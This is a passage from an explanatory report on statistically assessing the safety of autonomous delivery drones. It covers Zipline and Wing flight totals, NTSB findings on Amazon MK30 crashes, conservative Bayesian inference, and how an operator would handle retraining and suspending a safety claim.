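Zipline, an American company that delivers medical supplies, food and shopping, has published the largest totals. In July, it reported more than 2.5 million commercial deliveries and 135 million miles "without a safety incident" (Zipline, 2026). It didn't define "safety incident", but in January it had used the clearer phrase "without a serious injury". In May, it claimed no injuries or deaths in slides presented at an international aviation event (Zipline, 2026). Wing, Alphabet's drone company, says it has safely completed more than 750,000 home deliveries (Ellichipuram, 2026).

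Both companies are reporting on themselves, and "safely" is vague. If each delivery is one flight and nobody suffered a serious injury, the zero-failure formula gives these limits:

| Record | Flights | Upper limit on serious injuries, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zipline, all deliveries to July 2026 | 2.5 million | 1 in 835,000 flights |
| Zipline, January to July 2026 only | about 500,000 | 1 in 167,000 flights |
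| Wing, home deliveries to March 2026 | 750,000 | 1 in 250,000 flights |

2026 has its own row because Zipline's work has changed. The company's totals imply an average of about 62 miles per delivery up to January and about 20 miles since then. Zipline flies two kinds of aircraft, one for customers up to 72 miles away and one for customers up to 10 miles away. The recent flights therefore seem to be mostly short trips, whereas much of the older record comes from the long-range aircraft. Someone assessing the short-range drone should leave out those long-range flights.

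Even the full record does not quite show that Zipline meets SORA's limit of one death per million flight hours. If the drones averaged 60 miles per hour, they flew the 135 million miles in 2.25 million hours. With no deaths in that time, the upper bound on the death rate is about 1.3 per million hours.

Zipline compares its record of no injuries with driving the same distance on American roads, which it says would cause more than 100 injuries and at least one death. The difference in injuries is real, although many people hurt on roads are inside the vehicles, and these drones carry nobody. The comparison shows little about deaths, because a fleet that averages one death per 135 million miles has a 37% chance of causing none over that distance.

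### Why the totals don't measure the AI

A flight injures someone in an emergency only if the emergency happens and the protection then fails:

P(injury on a flight) = P(emergency on a flight) × P(injury, given an emergency)

The totals limit only the product. To get a limit for the emergency landing function, an assessor has to divide by the frequency of emergencies, which Zipline and Wing don't give with their totals. The result for Zipline's 2.5 million flights depends entirely on that missing figure:

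| Assumed frequency of emergencies | Expected emergencies | Upper limit on injuries per emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 flights | 250 | 1 in 83 |
| 1 in 100,000 flights | 25 | 1 in 8 |
| 1 in a million flights | 2.5 | no limit |

In the suburb example, 1 in 50 unguided landings strikes a person. If every strike causes a serious injury, only the top row would show that the drones do better than this rate. Even then, the network might not be the reason. Over farmland, where 1 in 1,000 unguided landings strikes someone, 250 emergencies would cause no strike 78% of the time without the network.

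The totals also don't show when a mitigation worked. Sequoia Capital's *Inside Zipline's Autonomous System* mentions a backup arrangement between two flight computers that recently saved a delivery in mid-flight. That was a demand on a mitigation, which succeeded, but the totals count it as just another delivery.

Zipline makes a delivery every 20 seconds. Even at that pace, if 1 in 10,000 flights had a real emergency, it would need about nine and a half years to collect 1,497 of them, and it couldn't retrain the network during that time.

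### What an operator has to log

An operator who wants a figure for the AI needs records of four kinds of event:

| Event | What to record | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Cause, place, weather, images, chosen spot and outcome, even if the network found no spot | The number of emergencies to divide by |
| Near miss | The closest distance to a person or aircraft | Evidence of danger before anyone is hurt |
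| Monitor alarm | What triggered it and whether it was right | The false alarm rate, and failures that the monitor caught |
| Missed detection | A person or object that the network didn't report but another source did | The failures that the monitor and the network both missed |

Missed detections are the hardest to log because the drone doesn't register them. For example, the PX4 software that Khatiri and colleagues studied records the autopilot's planned route and the corrected route from the obstacle avoidance program. If the two differ, the program has reacted to something. If the program misses an obstacle, the two routes stay the same, as they would if no obstacle were there.

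The operator therefore needs a second source of information. For aircraft, it can compare the camera's detections with the positions that other aircraft broadcast. If the camera misses 30 of 1,000 such aircraft passing within a kilometre, the miss rate is about 3%, at least for aircraft that broadcast. For people on the ground, reviewers can label a random sample of stored images without seeing the network's output. The sample has to be random because reviewing only flights with alarms would leave out people the monitor also missed.

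Official accident records can't replace these logs. On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a delivery, and then made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing. Amazon reported the event and the FAA began an inquiry, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) did not investigate because the event fell below its threshold, as FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* explains. A count of NTSB investigations would therefore miss this real demand on the drone's emergency landing function.

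### The investigated Amazon accidents

The NTSB has investigated several other MK30 accidents. They show how evidence can miss a failure, but none gives a failure rate for a neural network.

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new software at its range in Pendleton, Oregon, when a drone cut power to its propellers at 217 feet while preparing to land. Four minutes later, another did the same at 183 feet. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's probable cause for one of the crashes, a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report, says that faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, caused the software to register the drones as landed and switch off the propellers.

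Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. But according to FLYING, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The software update is therefore a better-supported cause than the weather.

The previous model, the MK27, also had two switches underneath that closed when it touched the ground. One person familiar with the drone told Bloomberg that its navigation system registered a landing only when two of the three sensors indicated one. A single false lidar reading could not have met that condition. Amazon called the report misleading and said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. The FAA approved changes to the altitude sensing in March 2025.

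The probable cause gives no sign of a learned component, and software doesn't need one to decide from a lidar reading whether a drone has landed. OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the incident to an "AI malfunction". But its summary is machine-written, and it treats the drones as AI systems because they are autonomous. A researcher using such entries to count failures of learned software would probably include this one by mistake.

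The update introduced the fault, so no number of flights with the earlier software could have revealed it. Tests of the camera network would also have missed it. Flights with the new version revealed it on a closed range, which is a good reason to repeat whole-drone tests after every update. The four-minute interval also shows that an update can put the same fault into every drone at once, so a fleet's failures may not be independent.

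An accident on 21 February 2025 is closer to the suburb example, because Amazon was testing the contingent landing function itself. The test team had put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the MK30 detected the other drone, descended and struck the cart. It then rose again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB attributed the accident to the drone's failure to stay clear of an obstacle.

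The report doesn't identify the software that should have kept the drone away from the cart, so it's unclear whether a learned component failed. Separate tests of the two tasks could have missed the problem, because a drone might avoid traffic above it in one test and a cart below it in another, yet fail when it has to do both at the same time.

In the crane collisions of 1 October 2025, evidence was missing partly because of when Amazon's ground crew scanned the surroundings. The crew did this from a roof twice a day. According to NTSB Reports (2025), a search site that copies the board's records, the morning scan took place at about 6:58. The crane was already on the building site but went up only between 7:30 and 8:00. The first drone hit it at 9:49, before the midday scan, in daylight and calm air, with ten miles of visibility.

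The planned route was at about 200 feet. The crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet and that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet. According to the record of the second collision on NTSB Reports, the other drone left the delivery centre more than seven minutes after the first drone's data stopped. It hit the same crane at 9:58.

Neither record gives a probable cause or mentions obstacle detection. It isn't clear whether a learned component was responsible for detecting the crane. Amazon has described using machine learning for moving objects and stereo vision for static ones, and a boom could be either. The software may have missed the boom, detected it too late, or detected it and chosen a bad manoeuvre. The stored images and the software's output for the last few seconds would help show which of these happened.

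Earlier flights without incident on the same route would not have tested the drone against this crane. Amazon responded by adding visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025). The inspections should reduce encounters with cranes, but they don't improve the drone's ability to avoid one.

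### Conservative Bayesian inference

Besides a count of failure-free flights, operators usually have design reviews, simulations and experience with earlier versions, all of which give some reason to expect a good result. An ordinary Bayesian analysis can include this evidence, but it requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify a particular distribution, and the choice can determine the answer.

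Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have worked on a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, and applied it to self-driving cars. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 80% sure that the network fails on at most 1 in 5,000 demands". The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with this statement gives the least confidence in the final claim.

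Call the prior confidence θ, the failure rate in the prior statement ε, and the less strict limit that the operator wants to claim b. After n demands without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is at most b is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

This comes from the worst case. If the prior statement is true, the network fails at rate ε, the highest rate the statement allows. If the statement is false, the network fails at a rate barely above b, which violates the claim but makes the violation as hard as possible to detect.

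For the suburb, let θ be 0.8, ε be 1 in 5,000 and b be 1 in 500. After 865 clean landings, the two powers are

0.9998⁸⁶⁵ = 0.841 and 0.998⁸⁶⁵ = 0.177

and the result is

(0.8 × 0.841) ÷ (0.8 × 0.841 + 0.2 × 0.177) = 0.95

The operator can therefore be 95% sure that the limit of 1 in 500 is met after 865 landings instead of 1,497. This 95% is a degree of belief that depends on the prior statement, so it differs from the statistical confidence of the earlier tests.

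The saving depends on the prior confidence:

| Prior confidence in 1 in 5,000 | Clean landings needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 500 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,634 |
| 80% | 865 |
| 90% | 415 |

If the assessor starts at 50% confidence, the method needs more landings than a plain test. An assessor who starts at 80% when the evidence justifies only 50% will report 95% confidence after 865 landings, but only 83% is guaranteed. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for judging a process by its earlier products gives 80% if all three earlier networks succeeded. But for each network, testing would have had to show a failure rate of at most 1 in 5,000, which takes about 15,000 landings without a failure in a plain test.

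Like a plain test, the method requires independent landings that resemble real emergencies, software that does not change, and an operator who notices every failure. It also requires the prior confidence to come from other evidence, because using the same landings to justify both θ and n would count them twice.

If the operator claims only its original failure rate, 1 in 5,000, clean landings don't raise the guaranteed confidence. In the worst case, the network fails either at exactly that rate or at a rate barely above it, and the operator can't distinguish the two with any number of landings.

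After a failure, the assessor also has to state the lowest failure rate the network could possibly have, because a perfect network would never have failed. If that limit is 1 in 100,000 and 1 of the 865 landings fails, the guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to about 10%. Most engineers would lower their own confidence much less, but the size of the drop follows from how little the assessor was willing to state at the start.

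### After retraining

A retrained network is a new component, even if its name and purpose stay the same. Suppose the network from the seasonal example fails on 1 in 5,000 landings over bare ground and 1 in 20 over snow, and its developers retrain it with winter images. The retrained network now fails on 1 in 200 landings over snow and 1 in 250 over bare ground. In a winter with snow in 40% of emergencies, the overall failure rate falls from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 230. In summer it rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 250, so the summer claim of 1 in 500 is now false, even though the developers can correctly report a large improvement for the winter.

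Some of the old evidence can still be useful if the operator measures what has changed. Let d be the probability that the new network fails on a demand that the old one would have passed. Then

p(new) ≤ p(old) + d

If the old network fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands and d is at most 1 in 1,000, the new network meets the limit of 1 in 500. Showing each of the two 1 in 1,000 limits with 95% confidence takes 2,995 demands, and the confidence that both hold may be as low as 90%. The operator can use the same recorded demands for both by running the new network on the stored images, without flying again.

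Testing the new network on recorded images works for a person detector, because its answer for an image doesn't affect that image. It is less reliable for choosing a landing spot. If the new network picks a different lawn, the drone would have flown towards it and taken pictures that were never recorded. The team needs a simulator or new flights for those cases. The developers must also keep the recorded images out of the training data.

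Conservative Bayesian inference is another way to use the old record. If the operator is 95% sure that the old network fails on at most 1 in 5,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, it can be at least 85% sure that the new one meets the same rate. With that 85% as the prior confidence, 672 clean landings with the new network support the claim of 1 in 500. But the operator needs evidence for the 90%, such as a comparison of both networks on the same demands. The winter example shows that having added more data is not enough evidence.

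If an update doesn't change the network's weights, the old tests may still apply, provided the network also receives the same inputs and runs on the same hardware. The December crashes show why the team has to check. For example, if a landing network resizes each image according to the drone's altitude, a faulty altitude reading after an update could make its outputs wrong even though its weights are the same. Parachute tests remain valid if the update doesn't affect the parachute or the speed and height at which it opens.

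In its slides for regulators, Zipline asks them to recognise test data from other countries and to avoid "resetting approvals for every deployment". This is reasonable for a new site with similar buildings, weather and traffic, but a retrained network or a very different city should require new evidence.

Operators can limit the danger of an update by first running the new network alongside the old one without letting it control the drone, then releasing it to a small part of the fleet. Zipline makes about 4,300 deliveries a day, so an update that made 1 in 1,000 flights crash would cause about four crashes a day across the whole fleet. If only 2% of flights used the new version, 35 days without a crash would rule out a crash rate that high with 95% confidence. But if emergencies happen on 1 in 10,000 flights, the chance of seeing even one in those 35 days is only about one in four, so the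 limited release would hardly test the landing network.

### Updating the safety case and suspending a claim

Every figure in the safety case should have a matching count in the flight records. Suppose the case assumes 1 emergency in 10,000 flights. After 50,000 flights, the operator expects 5 emergencies but finds 12. If the assumption were right, 12 or more would happen only about 0.5% of the time. The landing network may work as well as before, but at this frequency the drones would strike about 2.4 times as many people as the case predicts. The operator has to correct the figure and check whether the flight still meets its limit.

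An operator who checks the counts every week will eventually find an alarming number by chance. The operator should therefore decide in advance how often to check and what result requires action, just as a tester fixes the number of landings before a campaign.

Some events should suspend the claim at once, until someone has explained them:

- A drone strikes a person, or there are more dangerous touchdowns than the safety case allows.
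- Contact with a drone ends unexpectedly. In Tolleson, a rule against further take-offs on that route could have kept the second drone on the ground.
- Reviewers find that the network missed someone in conditions that the tests were supposed to cover.
- A hazard appears that the safety case left out, such as a crane that goes up after the morning scan.
- Monitor alarms become much more or much less frequent. Fewer alarms may mean that the monitor has stopped working.
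- The software, the camera or the area of operation changes without evidence that the old results still apply.
- Records of emergencies are missing. If 10 of 1,497 have no record and all 10 were failures, the failure rate is about 1 in 150 instead of below 1 in 500.

While the claim is suspended, the drones can keep flying over farmland if they meet their safety limit there without credit for the landing network. They have to stop flying over the suburb, where the operator relied on the network to reduce danger tenfold, until new evidence supports that reduction.
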